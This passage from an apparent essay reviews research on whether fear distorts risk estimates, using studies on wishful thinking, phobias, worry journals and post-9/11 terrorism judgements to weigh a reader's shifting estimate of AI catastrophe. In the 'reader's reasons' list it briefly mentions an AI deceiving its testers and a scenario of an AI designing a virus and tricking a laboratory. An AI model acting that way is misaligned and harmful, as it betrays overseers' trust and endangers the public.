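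The study's control group did not list any disasters, so it can't show whether naming six would make people less pessimistic even without the tsunami reminder. In a companion study with 105 people, the reminder increased sadness and anger as well as fear. Västfjäll and colleagues say that their results do not identify the exact psychological mechanism.

Other evidence counts against availability as the main explanation. Johnson and Tversky's story about a stabbing raised estimates of homicide no more than those of natural hazards, although it should have brought murders to mind more easily than floods. The studies by DeSteno and his coauthors also supported the feelings-as-information explanation over one based on memory.

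Availability is how easily something comes to mind. A related idea is that vivid images raise perceived risk by making people feel worse. *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception* (Sobkow, Traczyk and Zaleskiewicz, 2016) tested this in three experiments. In the first, 105 volunteers considered five risky situations, such as ignoring persistent medical problems. Some imagined and wrote down three bad consequences of each, while the others did simple sums. Those who imagined the consequences rated the situations as riskier (7.1 compared with 5.7 on a ten-point scale) and reported more negative feelings.

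In the second experiment, 124 people imagined either bad or good consequences, and the images were about equally intense in both groups. Sobkow and colleagues report that perceived risk was higher after the bad images, but their measure combined a question about how risky the situation was with one about whether the participant would take the risk. The two groups gave almost identical answers to the first question (7.11 after bad images and 7.19 after good ones) but differed on the second. Bad images apparently put people off taking the risk without making it look riskier.

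The third experiment separated stress from the risk being judged. Thirty-two students did difficult subtractions aloud, under time pressure and believing that the researchers were recording them. They also did an easy task, counting backwards from ten, and half of them did this one first. The subtractions raised their blood pressure. At intervals during both tasks, they imagined the consequences of various risky situations and rated how stressful and how risky the situations were. According to the abstract, participants rated the risks as higher under stress, but the effect of the stress task on perceived risk was not statistically significant (p = 0.329). The researchers found only an indirect connection, in which the students rated situations as more stressful after the subtractions and rated stressful situations as riskier. The confidence interval for that connection, 0.004 to 0.330, barely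 excluded zero.

None of the three experiments measured probability estimates. A situation can seem riskier because harm looks more likely or because the harm looks worse, and someone who has just pictured an untreated tumour may well be judging how bad the harm would be. Thinking up consequences may also remind a person of a real danger she had overlooked, in which case she is right to raise her estimate.

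There are no past AI catastrophes to recall, so any effect of availability has to work through imagined ones. How easily a reader can imagine a catastrophe depends partly on how well written the scenario she read was, and the quality of the writing isn't evidence of whether the catastrophe will happen.

### The reader's reasons, frightened and calm

Suppose that on her worst night the reader wrote down why she thought AI was likely to kill nearly everyone.

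1. An AI system deceived the people who were testing it.
2. A well-known researcher thinks that extinction is more likely than not.
3. An AI could design a deadly virus, trick a laboratory into making it, and have it released in several cities before anyone noticed.

A month later she makes a second list without looking at the first.

If fear narrowed her attention, the first list will be missing things she had the chance to read. Perhaps the article on deception also reported that the testers had set out to provoke it, and the article on the researcher quoted a colleague who put the risk below 1%. Suppose her background knowledge supported a doom estimate of 20%, or odds of one to four. She treats each of the first two reasons as twice as likely to turn up if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. Together they multiply the odds by four, which makes them even and raises her estimate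 to 50%. If the two points she missed deserve the same weight in the other direction, including them brings her estimate back to 20%.

She can check for this by reopening the articles and looking for what she left out. Her browsing history would also show whether she had opened only alarming articles. But a one-sided list doesn't prove her attention was biased, because the evidence may be one-sided too.

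Vivid imagery would appear in the third reason, which is a story with four steps: the AI designs the virus, deceives the laboratory, gets the virus released and escapes notice. If she gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told. On the second list, the same worry might appear as "AI could help to create a pandemic", without the laboratory or the cities.

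She can check for the effect of imagery by crossing out the details and seeing whether a reason remains. Here one does, and it covers many more routes to a pandemic than the story did. The 24% is the probability of one story, so she can't use it as her doom estimate.

If she treated her fear as evidence, the two lists could be identical, because the extra thirty points would come from the fear, which she never wrote down. Fear alone would justify those points only if a person who had read those articles were four times as likely to feel that afraid in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. But alarming articles frighten people in both worlds, so the true ratio is probably close to one.

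Unless she wrote something like "I can't shake the feeling that this is how it ends", the only sign that she treated her fear as evidence is that her estimate fell while her reasons stayed the same. This is a problem because fear as evidence is also the explanation that best fits Johnson and Tversky's results. Comparing her lists also works only if she wrote the first one at the time. If she reconstructs it a month later, she will rely on what comes to mind when she is calm. Even a list written that night may include reasons she found to support an estimate she had already settled on.

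A wish to be reassured could have the same result, because it too can change her estimate without changing her reasons. If her two lists match, she can conclude that something other than the reasons she listed changed her estimate, but not whether it distorted the first estimate or the second.

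## When the fear is about the danger being judged

The second premise extends the first to integral fear, such as the reader's fear of AI. The extension might fail partly because the articles that frightened her also informed her. It might also fail because integral fear, unlike incidental fear, gives her a motive to conclude that the danger is small. Deciding that AI is safe would bring her great relief, but it would bring none to a driver who has just escaped a crash. Fear of AI could therefore raise her estimate of the risk while the wish to escape that fear lowers it.

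### The same emotion with matched and unmatched threats

Researchers who want to know about integral emotion often study incidental emotion instead, partly because it is hard to justify frightening patients about their own illnesses. They assume that the two work alike. Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, tested this assumption in a preregistered meta-analysis of eight experiments with 5,336 participants. To keep the feeling equally strong in both conditions, they varied the outcome people judged rather than the emotion. For example, everyone might read the same frightening account of a disease, and then some would judge the risk of that disease (integral fear) while others judged an unrelated risk (incidental fear).

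The contrast was clearest for anger, which lowered people's perception of risk when it was incidental, as Lerner and Keltner had claimed, but raised it when it was integral. When both types of an emotion shifted risk perception in the same direction, the integral type had the larger effect. Ferrer and Ellis therefore advise against generalising from incidental emotions to integral ones.

If this holds for fear of AI, the experiments on unrelated hazards understate how far fear moves a doom estimate. They suggested a gap of about seven points between frightened and calm people, assuming that calm people's estimates vary by 20 points. Anger at AI companies would probably raise someone's doom estimate too, whereas anger about a parking ticket might lower it.

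A larger effect isn't necessarily a larger distortion, though. A frightening account of a disease usually contains facts about that disease but not about other risks, so some of the difference between integral and incidental effects could come from information rather than fear. To isolate fear, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same facts about a threat and frighten only one. Risk perception is also broader than judged probability. Ferrer and Ellis call their evidence preliminary.

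### Meeting a spider and being bitten by one

Someone who is afraid of spiders may overestimate her chance of coming across one, or the chance that it would bite her if she did. *What's the Risk?* (Hengen and Alpers, 2019) measured these two estimates separately in an online survey of 630 people, recruited largely through universities in German-speaking countries. One questionnaire asked how likely people were to meet a spider or a snake in various places, or to run into everyday causes of worry, in the next year and in their lifetimes. Another asked how likely bad outcomes, such as a bite or a panic attack, would be if they did. People answered on seven-point scales from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

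Fear of spiders was almost unrelated to how likely people thought they were to meet a spider (r = 0.04), and the same was true for snakes (0.07). Fear was much more closely related to what people expected to happen in an encounter. People who were more afraid of snakes thought bodily harm from snakes and spiders more likely (0.50), and people who were more afraid of spiders thought they were more likely to panic if they met one (0.84). Because people with a fear of spiders really do tend to panic around them, the ratings of bites and other injuries are a better guide than the 0.84 figure to how fear relates to the judged probability of danger.

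Hengen and Alpers conclude that fearful people expect worse outcomes from an encounter, not more encounters. But the outcome ratings are also probability judgments, since participants rated how likely each outcome was once the encounter had happened. A doom estimate combines both kinds of probability by multiplying the chance that someone builds an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe by the chance that such an AI then causes one. Suppose the reader, when calm, puts these at 80% and 25%, which gives 20%. To reach 50% without changing her view of what people will build, she would have to raise the 25% to 62.5%. If fear of AI works like fear of snakes, this second probability is the part of her estimate to check.

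Everyday worries were an exception. Habitual worriers thought everyday causes of worry were more likely to come up, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). Most people have a fair idea how often they see a spider, and perhaps that keeps even those who dread spiders from overestimating how often they will see one. Nobody has comparable experience of powerful AI, so fear might affect both parts of a doom estimate.

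The survey did not compare people's ratings with what later happened to them, so it can't show who was overestimating. Some of the laboratory studies that Hengen and Alpers review can show this, because the experimenters controlled the true rate. In these studies, people look at pictures of feared and neutral things and receive electric shocks after some of them. The shocks follow each kind of picture equally often, but fearful people tend to overestimate how often shocks follow the feared kind. In other studies, fearful people expected more shocks after feared pictures even before any shocks had occurred.

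The evidence is mixed. In a smaller questionnaire study, patients with anxiety disorders and people without them made the same mistakes, overestimating rare risks and underestimating common ones. Another study found that people with claustrophobia overestimated only the risks connected with their own fear, whereas Johnson and Tversky found a general rise in estimates.

### A high estimate also causes fear

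Someone who thinks snakes often bite has a good reason to fear them. The correlation of 0.50 that Hengen and Alpers found could therefore arise because fear raised the judged chance of harm, because a high judged chance of harm caused fear, or because something else, such as a childhood bite, caused both. Surveys about AI risk have the same problem. A researcher might conclude after years of calm study that extinction is more likely than not, and then start losing sleep over it. In a survey, she would count as a frightened person with a high risk estimate, although her fear had no effect on the estimate.

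Asking people more than once helps a little. If those who were unusually anxious in March gave higher estimates in April, even after allowing for their March estimates, their fear would at least have come first. But the same news could have frightened them at once and raised their estimates more slowly. Measuring trait anxiety would also help. A view about AI is unlikely to have given anyone a lifelong anxious disposition, so a link between trait anxiety and doom estimates would be hard to explain by reverse causation. However, anxious people differ from others in many other ways that could explain the link.

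Fear and a high estimate may also feed each other. Suppose a scare on the road raises someone's doom estimate by seven points. The higher number is itself frightening, and suppose each extra point causes enough fear to add another half a point. Her estimate then rises by 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 and so on, which adds up to 14 points. In general, if each point adds back k points, and k is between −1 and 1, an initial rise of x points becomes

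x / (1 − k)

To turn seven points into the reader's thirty, k would have to be about 0.77. If the wish to escape fear is stronger than fear's other effects, k is negative, and at −0.5 the seven points would shrink to fewer than five. The second premise implies that k is positive, but none of the studies discussed here measured it, for AI or anything else.

### Surveys of AI anxiety and doom estimates

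A limited search found no surveys from 2025 or 2026 that measured both people's anxiety about AI and how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, although such a survey may exist. It did find several that address one half of the question.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, attendees put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. The survey adapted its question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The 1,321 people who answered the original version gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The two groups are hard to compare because the audience chose to attend an event about AI risk, and the wording and answer format differed. Still, the audience's average was almost exactly the reader's estimate at her worst point, so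 we can't conclude from an estimate of 50% alone that someone is in acute distress.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines why some experts put the probability of doom near zero and others as high as 99%. It reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Differences in what people have read could also produce a correlation between fear and doom estimates, if the same reading affects both.

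Measures of AI anxiety often concern much smaller dangers than extinction. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), 109 students answered questions about their anxiety over learning to use AI and over its effects on work and people's habits. They agreed most strongly that they feared AI might make people lazier. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) analyses the fears of 330 people chosen to represent the US population. Lost job opportunities came up 144 times and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times, but these counts don't show how likely people thought either outcome was.

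If scores on the students' questionnaire were unrelated to doom estimates, it might only mean that the people who worry about their jobs are not the ones who worry about extinction. A more useful survey would separately measure general anxiety, fear of an AI catastrophe and how likely people think one is, then ask the same people again a few weeks later.

### Shocks, losses and wishful thinking

The strongest evidence against the second premise comes from experiments in which people underestimated the chance of the outcome that threatened them. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five such experiments with 1,714 participants. It defines wishful thinking as believing that a frightening outcome is less likely than it is because the belief relieves anxiety.

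In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which direction was dangerous. If the pattern tilted that way, they had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds; otherwise they were safe. The experimenters adjusted the shock until each person rated it 7 to 9 on a pain scale from 0 to 10. Participants' answers had no effect on whether the shock came, and they could earn money for accuracy, so they had every practical reason to report what they saw. The dangerous direction changed during the experiment, so a habit of answering "left" could not explain the results.

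Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patterns but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones, so they were more likely to mistake a dangerous pattern for a safe one than the reverse. The other experiments were online, and the threat was losing money. The table shows how much less accurate people were when the pattern was dangerous.

| Participants | Task | Threat | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
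| 60 | Tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| 221 | Tilt of one pattern | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 points |
| 426 | Overall tilt of eight patterns in a row | Losing £1 | 4.3 points |
| 407 | Whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 points |
| 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Losing £0.50 | About 14 points |

Across the first four experiments, people were right about 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the dangerous ones. Guessing would have given 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over chance.

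The effect is smaller when expressed as a change in judged probability. If half the patterns were dangerous, these averages mean that people identified about 46% of all patterns as dangerous, four percentage points too few. In the experiment with the largest effect, the shortfall was about eight points. The experiment with shocks also measured confidence, and people gave an average probability of 48.6% that a pattern was dangerous, when the true rate was 50%. All these shifts go in the opposite direction from the effect of incidental fear, and only the eight-point shift is larger than the rough estimate of seven points for that effect.

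Engelmann and colleagues tested several other explanations for the bias. Participants didn't seem to be giving the safe answer to prevent a loss, since 81% of those asked correctly said that their answers had no influence on losses, and this group was about as biased as the rest. Anxiety also didn't seem to have simply made people careless. When there was no threat at all, accuracy was between that for dangerous and safe patterns, as it should be if threat made people lean towards the safe answer. In the shock experiment, people's confidence ratings showed about as much bias as their answers, even though they could earn money by reporting their confidence honestly. This suggests that they believed the safe answer was more likely, and weren't just predicting what they wanted to happen, as an earlier meta-analysis found people sometimes do.

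### Ambiguous evidence and the price of being wrong

Engelmann and colleagues began with a model in which people weigh the comfort of a belief against its costs. If p is someone's honest probability that the pattern is dangerous, she talks herself into the lower probability

p̂ = p − σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Z is how bad the shock would be, q is the chance of a shock if the pattern is dangerous, and σ is how much the prospect of a shock troubles her. M is the prize for accuracy. λ is how hard it is for her to deceive herself, which increases as the evidence becomes clearer. The model therefore predicts more wishful thinking when the threat is worse, and less when the evidence is clearer or the prize is larger.

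The prediction about evidence held in all four experiments that tested it. With shocks, for example, accuracy dropped by about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and by about 8 points for the hardest. But raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 increased the bias by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant, even though it made people more anxious, with average ratings of 4.15 instead of 3.39 on a five-point scale.

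Bigger prizes for accuracy did little to reduce the bias unless they led people to gather better evidence. In the first three experiments, multiplying the prize by 20 to 200 made people take longer and concentrate harder, but they were no less biased. In the task with the dots, people could count them, and a bigger prize reduced wishful thinking among those who sometimes did. The 36 people who always counted were right 88% of the time and had little bias left.

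To explain these results, the researchers suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit that depends on how clear the evidence is, but not beyond it. If so, there is a lot of room for wishful thinking about AI, because the evidence is ambiguous and the reader has nothing to count. These experiments suggest that fear of AI would lower the reader's estimate of the danger.

It is less clear how much of the effect is due to fear, because wanting to avoid a loss might be enough to produce it. In the fifth experiment, 300 people could lose 50 pence at a time from a sum they already had, while another 300 could gain the same amount at a time, with the same possible earnings. Those facing losses were more anxious and leaned towards the good outcome, while those hoping for gains leaned slightly towards the bad one. In two of the earlier experiments, more anxious people also tended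 to show more wishful thinking, but the link was clearly significant only after the researchers excluded participants who found the instructions difficult. Anxiety is a plausible cause, but the £5 losses made people more anxious without reliably making them more biased.

### What might decide the direction

Fear of a danger goes with higher risk estimates in the studies of spiders and snakes, but with lower ones in the experiments on wishful thinking. Explanations for this difference are mostly conjecture.

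Ambiguity probably affects how far an estimate can move more than the direction it moves in. In the wishful thinking experiments, people leaned further towards safety when the pattern was hard to make out. But under Lerner and Keltner's original classification, fear was more strongly associated with pessimism about ambiguous events.

Control over the outcome may matter more. Participants waiting for a shock could do nothing to stop it, so a high estimate would only have made the wait more unpleasant. A driver who overestimates the chance of ice slows down, which may save her life. The reader can do little about AI, so she would seem prone to wishful thinking. But during her bad week she may have felt that she had to act, perhaps by changing careers or writing to politicians, and a high estimate would have supported that feeling. Engelmann and colleagues say that future experiments could test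 whether a chance to prevent the outcome reduces wishful thinking.

Engelmann and colleagues also suggest studying the effect of the length of the wait, which was never more than eight seconds in their experiments. A low doom estimate could comfort someone for decades before anything contradicted it, so the temptation to believe it might be stronger. On the other hand, a distant danger may not frighten people enough for them to need the comfort. People at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age, tend to be optimistic before they have a genetic test. But the researchers point out that this doesn't show that people are optimistic in order to avoid anxiety.

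Perhaps the most important difference is whether the person is already afraid. People with a fear of spiders have often had it for years, while a striped pattern is threatening only because an experimenter has just said it signals danger. People might use wishful thinking to avoid becoming afraid, but treat fear as evidence of danger once they feel it. That would fit both groups of studies. The reader had been frightened for a week when she said 50%, so she is probably more like the people with a fear of spiders.

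A little evidence suggests that people who are already anxious respond differently to a new threat. In *Stress Makes the Difference* (Hengen and Alpers, 2021), 87 people played a game in which they earned money by inflating a balloon but lost it if the balloon burst. People low in social anxiety took more risks when they expected to give a speech afterwards, while highly anxious people stayed cautious. But the study measured risk-taking rather than estimates of risk, and the researchers tested all the participants who did not expect a speech before those who did, rather than assigning people at random. In the pattern experiments, more anxious people showed more wishful thinking, which also counts against the idea, though their anxiety was much milder than the reader's.

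Even a direct measure of someone's wishful thinking in these tasks might not predict how they judge a danger like AI. In the working-paper version of *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) found no correlation between people's wishful thinking in the tasks and how much they worried about climate change, which, like AI, is a slow, global danger largely beyond one person's control.

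The reader's estimate was highest on the worst night of her bad week, when she was most afraid. If fear had mainly produced wishful thinking, her estimate should have been lowest then and risen as she calmed down. So her fear, the articles, or both must have raised it that night more than any wishful thinking lowered it, though wishful thinking could still explain some of her later revision.

The second premise is therefore less well supported than the first. It probably holds for people who are already badly frightened, but the evidence for that comes mostly from familiar dangers such as spiders and snakes. None of these studies tested it on a danger that has never happened.

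## How often anxious predictions come true

The third premise is that people estimate risks less accurately when they are frightened than when they are calm. Testing it means comparing what people predicted with what then happened. Researchers have done this for the everyday worries of anxious patients and, less directly, for Americans' fear of terrorism after September 2001, but nobody can do it for an AI catastrophe.

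### The Worry Outcome Journal

LaFreniere and Newman (2020), in *Exposing Worry's Deceit*, followed 29 people with generalized anxiety disorder, a condition in which people worry heavily and find it hard to stop. As part of a treatment called the Worry Outcome Journal, participants wrote down their worries when prompted for ten days and reviewed them online each night. They tracked the outcomes over thirty days, and independent raters then coded the records. The raters found that 91.4% of the predictions did not come true.

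That figure alone doesn't show that the participants misjudged anything. Someone who gives each of a hundred worries a 9% chance of coming true is well calibrated if about 91 of them don't. Like the people who fear brain tumours, the participants may have worried about things they knew were unlikely.

The most common result for an individual participant was that none of her worries came true. This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it sounds. If someone records ten unrelated worries, each with an 8.6% chance of coming true (the study's average rate), the chance that none comes true is 0.914¹⁰, or about 41%, and the chance that exactly one does is about 38%. Having no worries come true is therefore the most likely result even for someone who estimated all ten risks perfectly.

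When participants recorded their worries, they also estimated the probability that each would come true. On average, these estimates were much higher than the rate at which the worries came true. So this group's anxious estimates were too high, as the third premise requires.

Participants gave two probabilities for each worry, one emotional and one logical. In *Researchers Prove That What You're Worried About Isn't Likely to Come True*, the journalist Sloat quotes LaFreniere, who was surprised by how far apart these could be. Some people gave a worry an emotional probability of 85% and a logical probability of zero. The emotional estimate was much less accurate, but zero was also too low if those worries came true as often as the average worry.

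The reader's friend asked for one number without specifying a gut feeling or a reasoned estimate. If the reader gave her gut feeling on her worst night and her reasoned estimate a month later, the reasoned estimate might have been 20% all along. Her first answer of 50% would still have been a poor guide to the danger, but fear would not have damaged her reasoning.

LaFreniere and Newman's study had no comparison group without the disorder, so it can't show whether other people's worries are any better calibrated. It also counted only the dangers that participants thought of. If someone worried about losing her job, kept it, and then broke her leg, her journal would include the worry that didn't come true but not the injury. A full test of her judgment would also need to include the bad events she considered unlikely or never considered.

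Some worries may also have failed to come true because the person did something about them. A student who fears failing an exam may study harder and pass, but her fear could have been accurate about what would have happened otherwise. *Heart Rate Variability Moderates the Association Between Beliefs About Worry* describes interviews in which people with the disorder tended to say that worry helped them to prepare for the worst and to avoid it, and even that worrying about something made it less likely. LaFreniere told Sloat that his participants instead concluded from their journals that their worries had been illogical and had achieved nothing. But their conclusion doesn't establish how many of the feared events they had in fact prevented.

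### Estimates of terrorism after September 2001

The other test involves a danger more like AI. In November 2001, two months after the attacks on New York and Washington, Americans had almost no statistics for judging how likely another attack was. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, 2003) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 people, aged 13 to 88, and manipulated their emotions before asking for estimates.

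In the study reported in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003), a computer randomly assigned people to fear, anger or sadness. The fear group wrote about what frightened them most about the attacks, in enough detail that a reader might become afraid too. They then saw a picture and heard an audio clip about anthrax and bioterrorism. The anger group saw and heard people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks, and the sadness group saw and heard a pregnant widow mourning her husband. Everyone then estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, that each of eight events would happen to them in the next twelve months. Five of the events concerned terrorism, and three were routine risks such as getting the flu.

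Participants in the fear group gave higher estimates than those in the anger group. The same pattern appeared with emotions people felt before the experiment. This is also useful evidence for the second premise, because the fear was about terrorism itself and participants were estimating plain probabilities. However, a clip about anthrax may inform people about anthrax as well as frighten them. There was also no neutral group in 2001, so the difference between the groups doesn't show how much fear alone changed the estimates.

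Vedantam (2003) reported in *More Afraid Than We Should Be* that people, on average, gave themselves a 20% chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within the year, and gave the "average American" a 48% chance. Lerner told him that even the 20% would have required a September 11 "every day and then some". The arithmetic supports her, since a fifth of the country's roughly 285 million people is 57 million, or about 156,000 people hurt every day for a year. According to an article in Foreign Affairs, an American's chance of being killed by a terrorist is about one in four million per year, even with the September 2001 attacks included. If attacks injured a hundred people for each one they killed, the chance of being hurt would still be only about one in 40,000.

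Respondents gave the average American more than twice the risk they gave themselves. In a representative sample, the two averages should be close, so at least one was badly wrong whatever terrorists went on to do. Respondents may have been thinking of one enormous attack, such as the release of smallpox, that would reach nearly everyone. A one-in-five chance of that would give each person a risk of about 20%, and the daily arithmetic would not apply, because four years out of five would pass without an attack. But such an attack would threaten the average American as much as the respondent, so it would not explain the gap between the two estimates.

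The United States had no major terrorist attack in the following year. Fischhoff and colleagues accept that the lower estimates "proved to be more accurate", but warn that nobody can say which groups reasoned better without a formal analysis of the risks in November 2001. This caution matters most when comparing groups. People within 100 miles of the World Trade Center put their chance of being hurt in an attack at 30.6% on average, compared with 19.7% for people further away. The nearer group may have been right to expect more danger, since terrorists could well have returned to the same city, and one year without a major attack can't show whether it was.

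According to Vedantam, both the frightened and the angry participants greatly overestimated the risk. Fear therefore made people's estimates less accurate, as the third premise predicts, and anger made them more accurate. Anger gave people no special insight, though, since it would presumably have lowered their estimates just as much if a second attack had been coming, and the angry people would then have been less accurate than the frightened ones.

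### What people mean by 50%

Many of the highest estimates may not reflect what people thought the risk was. Fischhoff and colleagues noticed too many answers of exactly 50%. When asked their chance of being hurt in an attack, 43.6% of the people living near the World Trade Center gave that answer, as did 19.9% of those further away. Earlier research suggests that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea or would rather not think about it, especially when the event threatens them personally.

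Without these answers, the mean for people near New York falls from 30.6% to about 16%, and the mean for everyone else falls from 19.7% to about 12%. The gap between the two groups shrinks from eleven points to about three. The published averages therefore exaggerate how much people overestimated the risk, though the remaining estimates are still thousands of times too high, judging by the base rate in *Foreign Affairs*.

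The reader said 50% at her worst point. She may have meant that a catastrophe was as likely as not, or that she didn't know and couldn't bear to work it out. If she meant the second, there was no earlier estimate for her later 20% to replace. Her friend could have found out which she meant by asking whether she would be surprised to hear a careful person say 30%, or 70%.

### The same people a year later

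About a year after the first experiment, the researchers questioned 582 of the same people again. Half of them first reread the passage they had written in 2001, then saw a picture and heard a clip chosen to revive the same emotion (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003, *Evaluating the Success of Terror Risk Communications*). The other half went straight to the questions.

*Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) found that fear again raised estimates and anger again lowered them. The same pattern appeared in people's predictions, memories and judgments of past risks. Rereading one's own words from a year earlier provides hardly any new information about terrorism, so this result is harder to explain as a response to evidence.

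Overall, people in 2002 thought future attacks less likely than they had in 2001. The reader's estimate also fell, but a year without a major attack gave the people surveyed a good reason to lower theirs, and the reader had no comparable evidence. We can't tell from the survey how much of the drop came from that evidence and how much came from calming down.

People also remembered their 2001 predictions as more optimistic than they had been, according to Medical News Today's *Emotions continue to influence Americans' reaction to 9/11* (2005). An intensive procedure designed to correct this hindsight bias failed. Someone who calms down and has no written record of her estimate may therefore believe it was always close to her present one, though the reader can check with the friend who heard her say 50%.

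### Do anxious people detect danger better?

Anxious people might overestimate many dangers and still be better than others at noticing the real ones. Tsachi Ein-Dor and colleagues (2011) found some support for this by having small groups of students sit in a room that slowly filled with smoke, apparently from a faulty computer. Groups with more members who scored high in attachment anxiety, a tendency to fear rejection or abandonment, noticed the danger sooner. William Lee and colleagues (2006) studied British people born in 1946 and found that those whose teachers had considered them anxious at 13 were less likely to die in accidents as young adults.

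Both results suggest that anxiety can keep people safe, but neither study measured people's probability estimates. The anxious teenagers may have had fewer accidents because they drove slowly, not because they judged the risk accurately. Anyone could see or smell the smoke, so the students who noticed it first needed quick senses or a willingness to speak up, but did not have to weigh uncertain evidence. The laboratory evidence that anxious people notice threats sooner is also weak, as the dot-probe trials showed.

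Even a higher detection rate can be misleading, because someone can catch more threats simply by calling more things threatening. Suppose two people each look at 50 angry faces and 50 neutral ones, all blurred. The calm one identifies 30 of the angry faces and wrongly calls 5 of the neutral ones angry. The anxious one identifies 40 of the angry faces but wrongly calls 12 of the neutral ones angry. Under the standard model that psychologists use for such tasks, the two are about equally good at telling angry faces from neutral ones, but the anxious person needs less evidence before she says "angry".

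### The smoke-detector principle

Needing less evidence can be sensible. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke-detector principle. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because they could die if it stayed silent during a fire. Nesse argues that natural selection set defences such as fear and panic in the same way. When a false alarm does little harm and a missed danger does a great deal, the best setting produces many false alarms.

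In the simplest case, a precaution that costs C and fully prevents a loss of L is worth taking whenever the probability p of the danger satisfies

p > C / L

Suppose a woman often smells burning in her flat, and 2% of the time there is a real fire. Checking takes $5 worth of her time, and a fire she fails to catch costs $10,000. She should check whenever the chance of a fire is above 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%, so she should check every time. Over a hundred such smells, about 98 of her checks will find nothing, but checking every time costs $500, while ignoring them all costs $20,000 on average.

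She can follow this policy while believing the chance of a fire is 2%. Her false alarms come from the policy, and her estimate is still calibrated. If fear raised her estimate to 60%, she would make the same hundred trips and gain nothing from the mistake.

Overestimating the risk costs more when precautions are expensive. Suppose her only protection were an emergency crew that charged $3,000 per visit. At the true risk of 2%, a visit saves an average of $200, so she should not pay for it. If she believed the risk was 60%, a visit would seem to save $6,000, so she would pay. Across 100 smells, she would spend $300,000 to prevent $20,000 of damage.

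The smoke-detector principle therefore defends anxious behaviour much better than it defends anxious estimates. A supporter of anxious judgment might answer that evolution could not separate the two, because natural selection acts on whether an animal runs, and making a danger seem likely may be the easiest way to make it run. This would explain why frightened people give high probabilities, but those probabilities would still be too high. It would also support the third premise, by giving a reason to expect anxious people to overestimate danger.

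The principle also affects how to interpret the worry study. For each of the participants' worries that came true, almost eleven did not. That ratio would be good for a smoke alarm. Whether it was good for the participants depends on how much each worry harmed them and whether it helped when something bad did happen. They had a disorder defined partly by the distress that worry causes, so the harm was high. There is also some evidence that they would have managed without the warning. In 1999, Thomas Borkovec and colleagues had patients with the same disorder track their worries. About 15% came true, and in 79% of those cases the patients coped better than they had expected.

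The possible loss is so great that many precautions would be worth taking at either of the reader's estimates. She doesn't need to believe the risk is 50% to write to a politician or give money to AI safety research. The difference between 20% and 50% matters more for decisions that require a big sacrifice, such as giving up a career she likes or deciding not to have children.

### From many worries to one event

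A worry journal works because patients find out whether their predictions came true. *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder* describes a similar form on which patients must make each feared outcome concrete enough to test, by describing how a film director would set up the scene. "I will be late for work on Thursday" meets that standard. "AI will kill nearly everyone before 2100" is also concrete enough to film, but no patient will be able to record the result in time to learn from it.

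The reader could still use a journal to check her own predictions. Suppose she recorded fifty personal worries during anxious weeks, gave them an average probability of 60%, and found that 10% came true. She would know that her estimates run high when she is anxious, at least for worries of that kind. That would be better evidence about her than any average from 29 other people.

The same correction may not apply to her doom estimate. A probability of 60% means odds of 3 to 2, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so her anxious odds were 13.5 times too high. If her 50% doom estimate, which means even odds, were too high by the same factor, the corrected figure would be about 7%, far below even her calm estimate.

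That calculation assumes, without evidence, that she exaggerates the danger from AI by the same factor as her chance of missing a train. She knows from experience how often she misses trains, but she has no track record of AI catastrophes to check her estimate against. Her 50% may also have come partly from experts she had read, and any errors they made had nothing to do with her anxiety.

The low rate at which ordinary worries come true can't replace the missing track record. About one in ten personal worries comes true, but that rate depends on what people worry about, and a sample of worries about exams and illnesses is little guide to the risks of new technology. A long list of failed predictions of human extinction would be no more useful, because anyone alive to compile it would find that all of them had failed, whether the risk was large or small.

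## Whether calm people underestimate danger

The main objection to the third premise is that calm people have an optimism bias, so the reader's calm estimate may be the distorted one. Neil Weinstein described this bias in 1980, and some psychologists have since found signs that it disappears under threat. Since the midpoint is 35%, the objection succeeds only if her calm estimate of 20% is more than 15 points too low.

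### The belief-updating task

Much of the recent evidence comes from a task that Sharot, Korn and Dolan introduced in 2011. A participant estimates her chance of suffering some misfortune, such as a burglary. She then sees the base rate, meaning how often it happens to people like her, and estimates her own chance again. The base rate is good news if her first estimate was higher and bad news if it was lower. Researchers measure how far her estimate moves towards the base rate in each case.

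On average, people move further after good news. Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, describe the pattern with a simple model:

revision after good news = (S + A) × error

revision after bad news = (S − A) × error

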